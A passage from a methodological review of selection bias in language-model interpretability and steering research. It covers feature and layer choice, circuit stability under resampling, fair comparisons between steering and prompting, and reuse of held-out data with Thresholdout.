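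Guo and colleagues also tested whether the gradient leads to a better choice of features. For each task, they selected up to ten features on some prompts and ablated them together on others. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight on every task and model. Compared with sets chosen by FDFI, a more elaborate importance score, their effects were larger on average in three models and smaller in the fourth. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their overall results but before running it, and they avoided selection optimism by measuring effects on held-out prompts. The comparison measures only effect size, so a feature that greatly damages the output would count as a success.

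The gradient is also reliable only for small changes. Its predictions stayed close to the real effect when the steering strength equaled the feature's highest observed activity. At five times that strength, most were off by more than half. Strong steering therefore needs a direct test, whichever score is used to pick the features.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) also argue that the top-scoring features are often not the best to steer. In one experiment, they compared the top 100 features with 32 alternative sets, each made up of the top 50 and another 50 drawn at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100, which Liu and colleagues take as direct evidence that better combinations exist.

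The experiment can't establish that, because it compares the best of 32 scores with a single score. If all 33 sets were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, at least one alternative would beat the original 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues would need to score the winning sets again on new prompts.

Their proposed method, which adds features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, has better support. It raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring rule, by 0.02 to 4.5 points. But the method has two extra settings, and tuning them on the test data could account for gains of a point or less.

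### How much circuits change when the data are resampled

Some researchers look for a whole circuit, the set of components and connections that produce a behaviour. They score the importance of each connection, or edge, on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the edges whose average passes a cut-off.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much the circuit found depends on the prompts. It resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. It then measured the overlap between circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges.

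An edge's effect varies considerably between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the study found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean when measured exactly, and often larger than the mean when estimated with a fast approximation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is enough to reorder edges whose true effects differ by a few percent, and any edge near the cut-off can drop out of the circuit.

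Resampling may not explain all the variation in circuits. Circuits from newly generated datasets had an overlap of 0.790, although those datasets also differ by chance. A difference in dataset size might explain this overlap. Circuits from the same data can also change when the analysis settings vary.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report much more stable circuits, with an average overlap between 0.80 and 0.92 across six models and two tasks. But they used only three resamples, and their circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs. More importantly, their circuits kept 70% of all components. Two random selections of 70% would overlap by 0.54, while two small random sets of edges would hardly overlap at all. A stability threshold such as the 0.8 tentatively suggested in *Mechanistic Interpretability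 as Statistical Estimation* therefore means little unless researchers also report the overlap expected by chance.

An unstable circuit is a problem for claims that particular edges produce a behaviour, but someone who only wants to change the model needs to know whether the chosen components work better than others. Seth and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on yes-or-no questions while updating only 30% of its weights. In the most favourable case, choosing the weights with a circuit gave an accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 66.7% for a random choice. But they scored each model on 300 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Over all 16 combinations of model and selection method, the average advantage over random choice was −0.1 points.

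The choice mattered far more when they removed components. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy after they removed the 30% of components that one circuit method ranked lowest, but 51.9% after random removal. Two other circuit methods did little or no better than random, at 57.1% and 50.2%.

How well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour can be a badly misleading guide to which ranking method is best for pruning. Across ten ranking methods, this score had a correlation of −0.78 with the accuracy that remained after pruning. That was the most striking result in a larger set of experiments, and the sign of the correlation changed between tasks, so it doesn't show that faithful circuits are generally worse for pruning. Pruning the model with each method and comparing the accuracy of the pruned models directly is safer.

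## Choosing where and how strongly to steer

Ablating a head removes its contribution completely, but a team can add a steering vector at any strength, and the strength that works depends on the layer. What matters is roughly the size of the push relative to the activation it changes:

$$r = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|v\|}{\|h_\ell\|}$$

If $r$ is very small, the later layers receive almost the same input and the answer stays the same. If $r$ is too large, they receive an activation unlike any from training, and the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical. The lengths of $v$ and $h_\ell$ differ between layers and between models, so the same $\alpha$ can have a mild effect in one layer or model and ruin the output in another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested strengths from 500 to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only 50 to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations were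 smaller at the steered layer.

This is why layer and strength need a joint search. Suppose the invented team gets these rates of admitting ignorance:

| | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 42% | 48% | 61% |
| Layer 20 | 47% | 55% | 12% (mostly broken text) |

If the team fixes the strength at 4, picks the better layer and then tunes the strength there, it ends up at layer 20 with 55%. It finds the setting that reaches 61% only if it tries every pair of layer and strength.

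In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) searched a typical grid of every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, for methods that add a vector, whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. In a 32-layer model, that is about 54 settings with a nonzero strength. They discarded any setting that changed the model too much on ordinary instructions, then kept the one with the best validation score. They measured the change as the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and set the limit at 0.1.

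Without the limit, steering had a larger intended effect on refusal and hallucination, but its unintended effects on other safety tests often more than doubled.

### Limits on side effects are noisy too

A KL limit of this kind checks only one token per prompt, so it can miss text that breaks down a few sentences later. Other studies therefore score whole answers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) accepted a setting only if a language-model judge rated more than 28 of 32 answers as at least somewhat fluent. They needed this check because a judge can give broken text a high score for the target behaviour. In one of their examples, a strongly steered model agreed to a change in its writing style and then kept repeating the same question. The judge gave it 3 on a scale from −5 to 5 for willingness to be corrected, and 0 for fluency.

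With only 32 answers, a bad setting can pass by luck. A setting that breaks 20% of answers in the long run has a 9% chance of passing this check, and one that breaks 15% has a 27% chance. If a grid contains ten settings that each break 20%, and their results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes. The search is then quite likely to choose it, because settings that damage the text are often strong ones, which also score highest on the behaviour.

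The winner's measured rate of broken text is therefore too low on average, for the same reason that its measured gain is too high, so the team has to measure both again on the confirmation set. At a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is 5.3 points with 32 answers and 1.7 points with 300. Setting a stricter limit during the search than the one the team wants to claim also helps. For example, a team that wants to claim steering breaks fewer than 10% of answers might accept only settings that break at most 5% of the selection answers.

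Ye and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable, so they didn't need a separate fluency limit. A single confirmation score then covers both requirements, but damage to other abilities needs its own test.

That damage can be large. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method that strengthens the influence of the system prompt and weakens that of a conflicting user request. One version, at the default strengths, raised the rate at which a Llama model followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 82.9%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6. With much weaker suppression of the user's request, the model followed the system prompt 60.6% of the time and scored 64.2 on MMLU. The better setting depends on how much loss of ability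 a user will accept, so the team should set that limit before it sees the scores.

### A joint search that held up on new questions

Ye and colleagues searched jointly over the layer they read activations from, the layer they added the vector to, and the strength. For most recipes they tried four depths for each of these two layers, which makes 16 pairs before counting strengths. They repeated the search for each of 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer, with 70 to 100 questions per target.

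In their held-out check on five random splits, they chose all three settings on the validation questions, separately for each combination of model, target, activation source and vector recipe. The table gives the gains in success rate over steering with vectors averaged across finished answers, not over the unsteered model. The uncertainty intervals account for variation between splits, targets and questions.

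| Model | Read at the end of an instruction | Read after an instruction, examples and the start of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.198 (0.147 to 0.249) | 0.253 (0.192 to 0.315) |
| Qwen | 0.287 (0.219 to 0.354) | 0.414 (0.325 to 0.492) |
| Gemma | 0.281 (0.208 to 0.348) | 0.320 (0.251 to 0.388) |

For the second kind of vector, the prompt included three worked examples and the first words of a new answer, stopping just before the target behaviour would appear. All six gains are clearly above zero.

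Ye and colleagues had already compared six sources of activations on all the questions, and the splits did not repeat that comparison. Reading activations at the end of an instruction worked best on average, and averaging them over finished answers worked worst. The measured gap between the best and worst of six sources is biased upward, but the bias is probably small here. With this many questions, six equally good sources would show an average gap of at most about 0.05.

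For Gemma and Llama, one recipe also picked the best-performing sparse-autoencoder feature, and the study doesn't list this among the choices made on validation questions. Picking the feature this way can't explain the overall result, because Qwen had no autoencoder and showed the largest gains.

The check supports the comparison between sources, but it doesn't correct the absolute success rates, such as the 47.6% average for vectors read at the end of an instruction. The study reports only differences for the held-out questions.

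### A strength fixed on half the questions

Kelkar and colleagues simplified the search by choosing the middle layer of each model in advance. They wanted to know whether ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic or Judge reduce sycophancy as well as a vector built for that purpose. Each of their 300 questions states a user's opinion on a philosophical issue and offers two answers. The score is the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus the log-probability of the other answer.

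They divided the questions into a tuning half and a test half, keeping both answer orders of a question together. On the tuning half, they tried eight strengths, four in each direction. They kept the one that moved the score furthest in the expected direction, compared with random vectors of the same strength. They repeated this for five tuning seeds, fixed the strength chosen most often, and used it for three test seeds.

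The targeted vector lowered the score by 0.88 on Gemma and 1.97 on Qwen. On average, the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors achieved 68% of that reduction on Gemma and 98% on Qwen.

Kelkar and colleagues disclose in a footnote that their test questions were not fully held out. Within each seed, the tuning and test halves shared no questions. But the final steering strength depended on several seeds, and 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test half (12% to 15%) were also in another seed's tuning half. They calculated the overlap from their released code and did not measure its effect on the results.

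A rough calculation suggests that the overlap has a very small effect. Choosing the strength inflates results on the reused questions about as much as on the other tuning questions, and the reused questions make up at most 15% of a test half. If this choice had inflated the tuning result by 0.10, the overlap would inflate the test result by only about 0.015. The true inflation was probably even smaller, because the tested strengths were far apart and the search chose the same size for the targeted vector and all three roles (2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen).

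The three test seeds each draw 150 questions from the same pool of 300, so their test sets must overlap. A result that is significant on all three seeds is therefore weaker evidence than three independent replications would be.

The choice of roles affected the headline figures more than the overlap could have. Kelkar and colleagues tested two more critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, but left them out of the averages after seeing the results, because the search had chosen opposite directions for them on the two models. Both roles reduced sycophancy at the chosen strengths. Including them lowers the average from 68% to 59% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma, and from 98% to 92% on Qwen. To their credit, they reported the results for all the dropped conditions, which makes this calculation possible.

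The search also had no fluency limit. For the Pacifist role on Qwen, it chose a strength of 500, at which the model kept repeating the same phrase. The study flagged this setting as degraded and omitted it from the main results, but a fluency limit would have excluded it during the search. The study did not test whether steering harmed the models' general abilities.

### Ranking the layers before steering

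A full grid is expensive when the model has to write an answer to every question at every setting. Hundia and colleagues considered 22 layers and five strengths, which meant 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. To reduce this, they ranked the layers by how well the training activations separate along the steering direction. At each layer, they projected the activations with and without the behaviour onto the line through the two group averages, and calculated

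$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the averages of the projected values in the two groups, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. The activations are already available from computing the vector, so the ranking requires no steered runs. The team then steers only at the top layer, which takes five runs, or at the top three, which takes 15.

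They tested this on five behaviours and three models. The table shows how much of the full search's gain over the unsteered model the shorter searches achieved, as the median over 15 combinations of behaviour and model:

| Task and source of the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
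| Free text, end of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

In some cases, the shortlist performed much worse than its median results. Steering Llama towards hallucination with vectors from the end of the prompt raised the score from 0.28 to 0.60 at the best of the top three layers, but to 0.97 in the full search. Relying on the shortlist would have missed more than half of the available effect.

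These percentages also depend on how the study chose the "best" layer in the full search. If a team picks that layer on test data, its score is inflated, and the share recovered by a shorter search looks too small. Hundia and colleagues say that they made every choice on validation data and used the test data only for scoring. If so, the full search should sometimes choose a layer that does worse on the test set than the shorter search's choice. This never happened in their 60 comparisons. The full search scored higher in 34 and the same in 26.

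That is surprising with test sets of only 32 or 50 items, especially since several differences were just 0.01. Choosing on test data would produce this pattern automatically, but the tables don't show whether this happened. The best of the top three layers never scored below the top layer either. If test data influenced both choices, the percentages in the last column could be too high or too low.

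Shortening the search from 110 settings to 15 cuts the number of runs by 86%, but it reduces optimism by only about a third, according to the earlier formula for equally good settings with independent noise. The winner from a shortlist therefore still needs a confirmation set.

### A score that prefers the opposite kind of layer

Ranking by $d'$ favours layers where the two groups form tight, well-separated clusters. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue for nearly the opposite. They standardise the activations and treat the difference between the two activations in each contrastive pair as a point. A layer's score is the total length of the shortest possible tree of straight lines connecting these points, so it is high when the differences vary greatly from pair to pair. They prove that if this variation grows while the group averages and the standardisation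 stay fixed, their score rises and a standard measure of separability falls.

They compared their method with LayerNavigator, which ranks layers by separability and by how consistently the pairs point in the same direction. The test covered five models, six personality traits and one, two or three steered layers, using 100 evaluation items and a fixed steering strength of 1. They report that their method won 10 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four.

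Those numbers match a variant that first rescales every difference to the same length. The main version won seven, lost seven and tied one. The argument for the method was that LayerNavigator ignores the lengths of these differences, but the variant ignores them too, so its better record is hard to reconcile with that argument. Choosing between the two versions by their evaluation scores is also selection, so the variant's record needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to make the choice.

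A search that steers the model on validation prompts raised the average probability of the desired answer to 81.25%, compared with 78.90% for the main version of the topological score, but took 15.9 minutes for all six traits instead of 8.4. When such a search adds only a few minutes, there is little reason to avoid it. A shortlist is more useful when each run involves long answers and a paid judge.

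### Generating questions for the search

A team that is short of questions but not computing time can have a language model write a synthetic validation set. The team chooses the layer and strength on the generated questions and keeps its real questions for confirmation. Selection then doesn't inflate the confirmation score, provided that the generated questions are not rewordings of the real ones.

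The team risks selection regret, because the setting that works best on generated questions may work poorly on real ones. To check for this, it can set aside a few dozen real questions, run five or six widely spaced settings on both sets, and see whether the settings rank in a similar order. It should also read some of the generated items. Hundia and colleagues generated training pairs by asking another model to edit answers so that they showed a behaviour. Many of the original answers, which were supposed to lack the behaviour, avoided taking a position, so the pairs were not real contrasts. A synthetic validation set with the same fault could give a vector a high score for making the model more decisive.

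### A procedure for the search

1. Before the first run, write down the layers, the strengths, the measure of success and the acceptable side effects. Choose strengths relative to the typical length of the activations at each layer, and include a strength of zero.
2. If the full grid is too expensive, shortlist layers using the training activations. Add two or three evenly spaced layers in case the ranking is wrong.
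3. Run every remaining pair of layer and strength on the same selection questions, and save the result for each question.
4. Discard settings that exceed the stricter search limit on side effects, then take the best of the rest. If several are nearly equal, choose the weakest.
5. Give the comparison methods a similar search, including a plain prompt and random vectors.
6. Score the chosen setting on the confirmation set once, for the behaviour, the readability of the text and general ability. If it exceeds the limit on side effects there, report that it failed.
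7. Publish the scores for the whole grid, with one table or heat map for the behaviour and another for the side effects. Mark the chosen setting and those that the limit excluded, and give the number of questions. Report the confirmation result separately, because the scores on the grid come from the selection set.

The scores across all the steering locations and strengths tried show whether settings close to the best one also score well. If they score poorly, the best score is more likely to be luck. As with a probe's layer curve, the best setting's lead over the average setting is an upper estimate of how much selection inflated its score, provided the average excludes settings that make the generated text incoherent.

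Zeng and colleagues published such a surface for their two strengths, with 24 combinations. The average score changed little over a wide range, so a lucky choice of default could not have raised it much. They also plotted each type of task separately, which revealed a problem not visible in the average. At extreme strengths, the model seemed to resist more hijacking attempts, but only because its text had become too incoherent to carry out the attacker's request.

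## Choosing prompts and tuning the baseline

A steering study also depends on the wording of its prompts. The hypothetical team needs contrastive prompts to compute its vector and a template (the system prompt and question format) for testing the model. To find out whether steering is worthwhile, it also needs a baseline, such as telling the unsteered model to admit when it doesn't know something. The team can tune any of these to its evaluation questions.

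| Prompt | How it can fit the evaluation | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prompts | The team compares several sets and keeps the one whose vector scores best | Questions and templates that played no part in the comparison |
| Test template | The team tries several templates and reports the one with the largest gain | Whole templates |
| Rival instruction | The team rewrites the instruction after seeing which answers failed | Questions, with all others on the same topic |

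### How each prompt can fit the evaluation

The blog post *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* shows how a search over contrastive prompts can go wrong. Its author wanted to make GPT-2 XL talk about weddings. ChatGPT wrote candidate prompt pairs, and GPT-3 graded the steered text on a few test prompts. The third-best vector did very well on one test prompt and poorly on another, so a different set of test prompts could have changed the ranking. The author then averaged the top three vectors, because they succeeded on different prompts, and the average beat all three. The improvement may be real, since averaging can cancel out irrelevant features of individual pairs. But the author used the same test prompts to pick the three vectors and to score their average, so the improvement needs to be tested on new ones.

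Checking a gain from the best of several test templates requires new templates as well as new questions. Suppose steering raises the invented team's success rate by an average of 10 points across all reasonable templates, but the true gain varies between templates with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the team tries ten templates and reports the best, it will find a gain of about 16 points, even if it tests each one on unlimited questions. New questions in that template will confirm the 16 points, because steering works that well there. On new templates, the gain will average about 10 points.

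The team could write twelve templates, use six during the search, and score the confirmation questions using only the other six. The choice of templates alone would still contribute a standard error of 1.6 points, no matter how many questions the team asks.

A similar problem can affect training. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained a small Qwen model with five versions of a reinforcement-learning recipe and measured how often it followed a passage that contradicted its memory. The largest gain, 3.6 points, came from a version whose training prompt emphasised the evidence. Over four training runs, the gain averaged 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero. On two other datasets, the trained model did about as well as the original model.

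An instruction can fit the evaluation even more directly, because it can contain the answers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had one language model rewrite prompts for another. Accuracy was 95.3% when the rewriting model was given the test questions and 73.4% when it wasn't.

### Choosing a prompt from a few examples

Around 2020, researchers often said that language models learned tasks from a handful of examples, although they had used many more examples to choose the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested what happens when researchers choose the prompt by cross-validation on only five examples. They gave nine models 41 fact-recall tasks, such as naming a person's birthplace, with an average of 12 candidate prompts per task.

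The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. About a quarter of the time, it lowered accuracy by around 13 points. These losses are mostly selection regret. But Perez and colleagues seem to have identified the best prompt by its test score, which would somewhat overstate the gap.

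Newer models still have this problem. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used an automated optimiser to rewrite the two system prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. They chose the version that scored best on 24 validation tasks and tested it on 500 tasks about other topics. Mitra and Mahmud measured the same kind of loss for 17 rewritten prompts, ten of them for subjects in the MMLU knowledge test.

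| Prompts | Validation items | Gain on validation | Gain on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues (scale of 0 to 1) | 24 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Mitra and Mahmud, MMLU | 25 per subject | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Mitra and Mahmud, other tasks | 14 to 32 | 15.0 points | 8.9 points |

Lumer and colleagues attribute the lost gain to selecting the prompt on a small, noisy sample. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers, but these did not raise the score even on the training questions they came from. A rough calculation supports their explanation. Their interval for the 500 tasks implies that a difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 0.065 on 24 tasks. Choosing the best of six equally good rewrites would then inflate the measured gain by up to 0.08 on average. The actual loss was 0.123, and chance could easily account for the rest.

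The losses Mitra and Mahmud measured have more than one cause, because the optimiser also received the validation questions as feedback. In eight of the 17 cases, they kept the last prompt instead of the one with the best validation score. Six of those eight were MMLU prompts, which may partly explain why the MMLU gains shrank so little.

A small validation set can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development questions right but differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 new ones, a gap equal to only two answers on a 24-question set.

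The chosen prompt can even be worse than the starting prompt. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0% on a 50-question test, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. The starting prompt should therefore stay among the candidates. Mitra and Mahmud dropped it after the first rewrite, and two of their 17 final prompts did worse than the starting prompt even on the validation questions.

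### A hundred tries against one

Suppose steering and prompting are equally good, and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries 100 steering settings and one instruction. The best steering score will exceed the instruction's score by an average of $2\kappa_{100} = 2 \times 2.51 \approx 5$ points. The instruction has only a 1 in 101 chance of getting the highest score, so steering will score higher about 99% of the time.

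A confirmation set removes all of this advantage if the settings are equally good, but only part of it if some are truly better than others. The last column of the next table assumes that the true scores of both steering settings and instructions vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Instructions tried | Steering's average lead on selection data, equal quality | Chance that steering wins there | Steering's average lead on fresh data, varying quality |
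|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 99% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 91% | 1.4 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 76% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the chosen steering setting really does score 3.5 points higher than the one instruction, and the held-out data make both scores accurate. But the comparison is unfair because a search over 100 instructions would have found an equally large improvement, so the difference is not evidence that steering is the better method.

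*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared ways of accepting rewritten prompts. Using validation data to choose among five rewrites worked significantly better than accepting each rewrite without a check, but checking a single rewrite against the current prompt gave no significant improvement. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from having more prompts to choose from, which a baseline with a single instruction doesn't have.

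### How AxBench compares steering with prompting

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave steering more tries than prompting, and prompting still performed better. The task was to make two Gemma models work a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. The study tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. A judge model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

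For each concept, they sampled ten instructions and generated answers at 14 steering strengths, which they call factors. They chose the factor on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. They describe this split in their account of the method, but in the results section they say only that they chose the factor with the highest score, which could suggest that they selected it on the test data. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote one prompt per concept, with no search over alternatives.

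| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Unequal tuning can't explain this result, because the method with fewer tries won. The split also kept factors that did well by chance from inflating the steering scores. But five instructions are very few for choosing among 14 factors, so regret from choosing suboptimal factors probably lowered those scores. This regret is unlikely to explain the large gaps in the table, though it might matter at layer 10 of the smaller model, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698.

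Wu and colleagues also tuned the training of several methods on ten of the 500 concepts. This 2% overlap can hardly have changed the averages. They also chose ReFT-r1's training settings by how well it detected concepts, which is a more serious concern because other settings might have made it steer better.

### Newer comparisons

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering methods to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations. Their best method steers at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, it scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 1.075 for prompting.

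They took the prompting scores from Wu and colleagues, so they still compared steering with one untuned prompt per concept. On the larger model, the winner was the only one of their four all-layer versions to beat prompting. Picking the best of four equally good versions raises the winner's score by up to about one standard error, so the lead of 0.045 there is less convincing than the lead of 0.140 on the smaller model. On a test of formatting instructions, the best steering method beat prompting on two of four models, but scored 71.9% against prompting's 85.7% on Gemma-2-9B.

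Heyman and Vandeputte separated tuning from evaluation more thoroughly in their test of personality traits. They tuned the methods on apathy and humour, then tested them on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They used the test questions to adjust the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. This probably added little bias, because they did not choose the strength with the highest trait score. Steering scored about one point higher than prompting on two models and 12 points higher on the third.

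In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tuned steering much more than prompting. They chose the steering settings for each concept by three-fold cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, then took a majority vote across the folds, so all the evaluation prompts influenced the final settings. The prompting baseline was one short instruction. Prompting still did better than steering on AxBench for all three models, while steering did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion.

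In at least one case, steering beat prompting only because of the extra tuning. On the personality test, the Qwen model scored 86.3 with fully tuned steering and 85.8 with prompting. With two of the steering settings fixed at common values, it scored 84.2.

The truthfulness comparison has a different problem, because the instruction lowered Gemma's score from 79.5 with no instruction to 71.9. Steering raised it to 92.2, a large improvement over the unmodified model, but we can't conclude much from this about how steering compares with a good instruction.

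When Gupta and Gupta tried to make the untrained model follow the passage, steering succeeded on 56.9% of 137 questions and a prompt from earlier work on 55.5%, a difference of two answers. They had tested several steering strengths on the same questions. If the two methods gave different outcomes on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points, so this test can't show which method is better.

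### What counts as an equal budget

To compare methods fairly, a team should give every method the same selection questions and the same number of scored candidates, then score each method's winner once on the confirmation set. The count should include every layer, strength, set of contrastive prompts and abandoned version that the team scored. If the team can't equalise the counts, it should give the extra candidates to the method it hopes to beat.

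Steering usually has more numerical settings, but a team can also vary an instruction's wording, position and accompanying examples. To match a steering grid of 320 settings, the team can have a language model write 320 instructions, or it can shortlist 40 steering settings and write 40 instructions. The instructions should differ in substance, because 40 close paraphrases will probably get similar scores, and picking the best one would then gain little.

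Trying the same number of candidates for each method may not mean equal effort or computing. Default settings for a steering method may come from months of earlier experiments, while the team may have written the instruction in five minutes. Long prompts also take more computing to run than short ones. If the team wants to know which method works better for a fixed amount of computing or staff time, it should equalise that instead, and also report the number of candidates.

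If the team has saved every candidate's result on every selection question, it can also compare the methods at different numbers of tries without any new runs. For ten tries, it draws ten candidates of each method at random, picks each method's best candidate on half of the questions, and scores it on the other half. The average score over many draws estimates how well each method does with ten tries. Repeating this for other numbers of tries gives a curve for each method, which may show that prompting is better after five tries and steering after a hundred.

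## Returning to the same held-out data

Suppose the team in our example sets aside 200 confirmation questions and scores its winning setting on them once, as planned. The gain is 6 points, not the 18 it saw during the search. Someone reads the failures, notices that many are about future events, and adds a sentence about them to the system prompt. The team scores the same questions again, and the gain is 8 points. After eight more changes, each scored on these questions, the gain is 13. The team never ran a sweep on them, but it had seen nine earlier scores when it made the tenth version, so the 13 is probably too high. Some of the changes may well have helped, but the team can no longer use these questions to measure how much.

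This is adaptive analysis: later questions depend on answers already obtained from the same data.

### How quickly the error can grow

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, described the problem as a series of queries. A query gives each item (here, a question) a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the model steered at layer 14 admits ignorance and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst wants the average over all questions of this kind but sees only the average over $n$ sampled ones. The error is the largest gap between these two averages across $k$ queries.

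If the analyst writes down all $k$ queries in advance, the error is of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, the same slow growth as when selecting the best of many layers. If later queries depend on earlier answers, the error can reach order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives an example in which the labels are coin flips. The analyst measures how well each of $k-1$ yes-or-no features predicts the label on a sample of size $n$, keeps those above 50%, and then measures the accuracy of their majority vote on the same sample. The vote's true accuracy is 50%, but its accuracy on the sample is 55% when $k$ is a tenth of $n$ and 67% when $k$ equals $n$.

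The vote does so well because it adds up many small chance advantages. Each feature the analyst keeps has a chance advantage of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ on these items. Across $k$ features, the total advantage grows like $k/\sqrt{n}$, while the random noise in the vote grows only like $\sqrt{k}$, so their ratio is $\sqrt{k/n}$. A steering team would repeat this mistake if it ranked 1,000 heads by their separate effects on the confirmation questions, steered the best 48 together, and scored the result on the same questions. Trying 48 strengths and keeping one inflates the score much less, because the result includes only one candidate's chance advantage.

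The simple remedy is to use fresh questions for every query. In the worst case, as *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) points out, exact answers from a reused set need just as much data as that. But adding random noise to each answer does better. The noise hides the contribution of any single item, so the analyst can't tune later queries to particular items. The formal condition is differential privacy, which comes from research on protecting personal records. An algorithm $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item and any set of outcomes $E$,

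$$\Pr[M(S) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in E] + \delta$$

with small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Dwork and colleagues proved that a query produced under this condition has nearly the same average on the sample as in the population, however the analyst arrived at it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the total error to that order.

The next table gives these rates for 100 queries with all constants set to 1, so the figures show how the methods compare and are not predictions.

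| Method | Rate | 200 items | 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance | $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Adaptive queries, exact answers | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 0.71 | 0.071 |
| Adaptive queries, noisy answers | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.22 | 0.022 |

The noise is a modest drawback with 20,000 items, but with 200 its standard deviation would be about 22 percentage points, far more than most steering gains.

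### Thresholdout

In many projects the analyst can look at the training data freely and needs protection only for the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this case. A program keeps the holdout, and the analyst submits queries to it. The program has a threshold $T$, a noise level, and a budget $B$ for the number of times it may reveal a holdout value:

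1. Compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than $T$ plus some random noise, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus fresh noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Queries that don't overfit use almost none of the budget, so the program can answer a very large number of them. Only queries that look better or worse on the training data than on the holdout use it up.

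To test the algorithm, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip. They used half the items for training and half as the holdout. Their simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both halves and a size of at least one standard error on each. It then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%, though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

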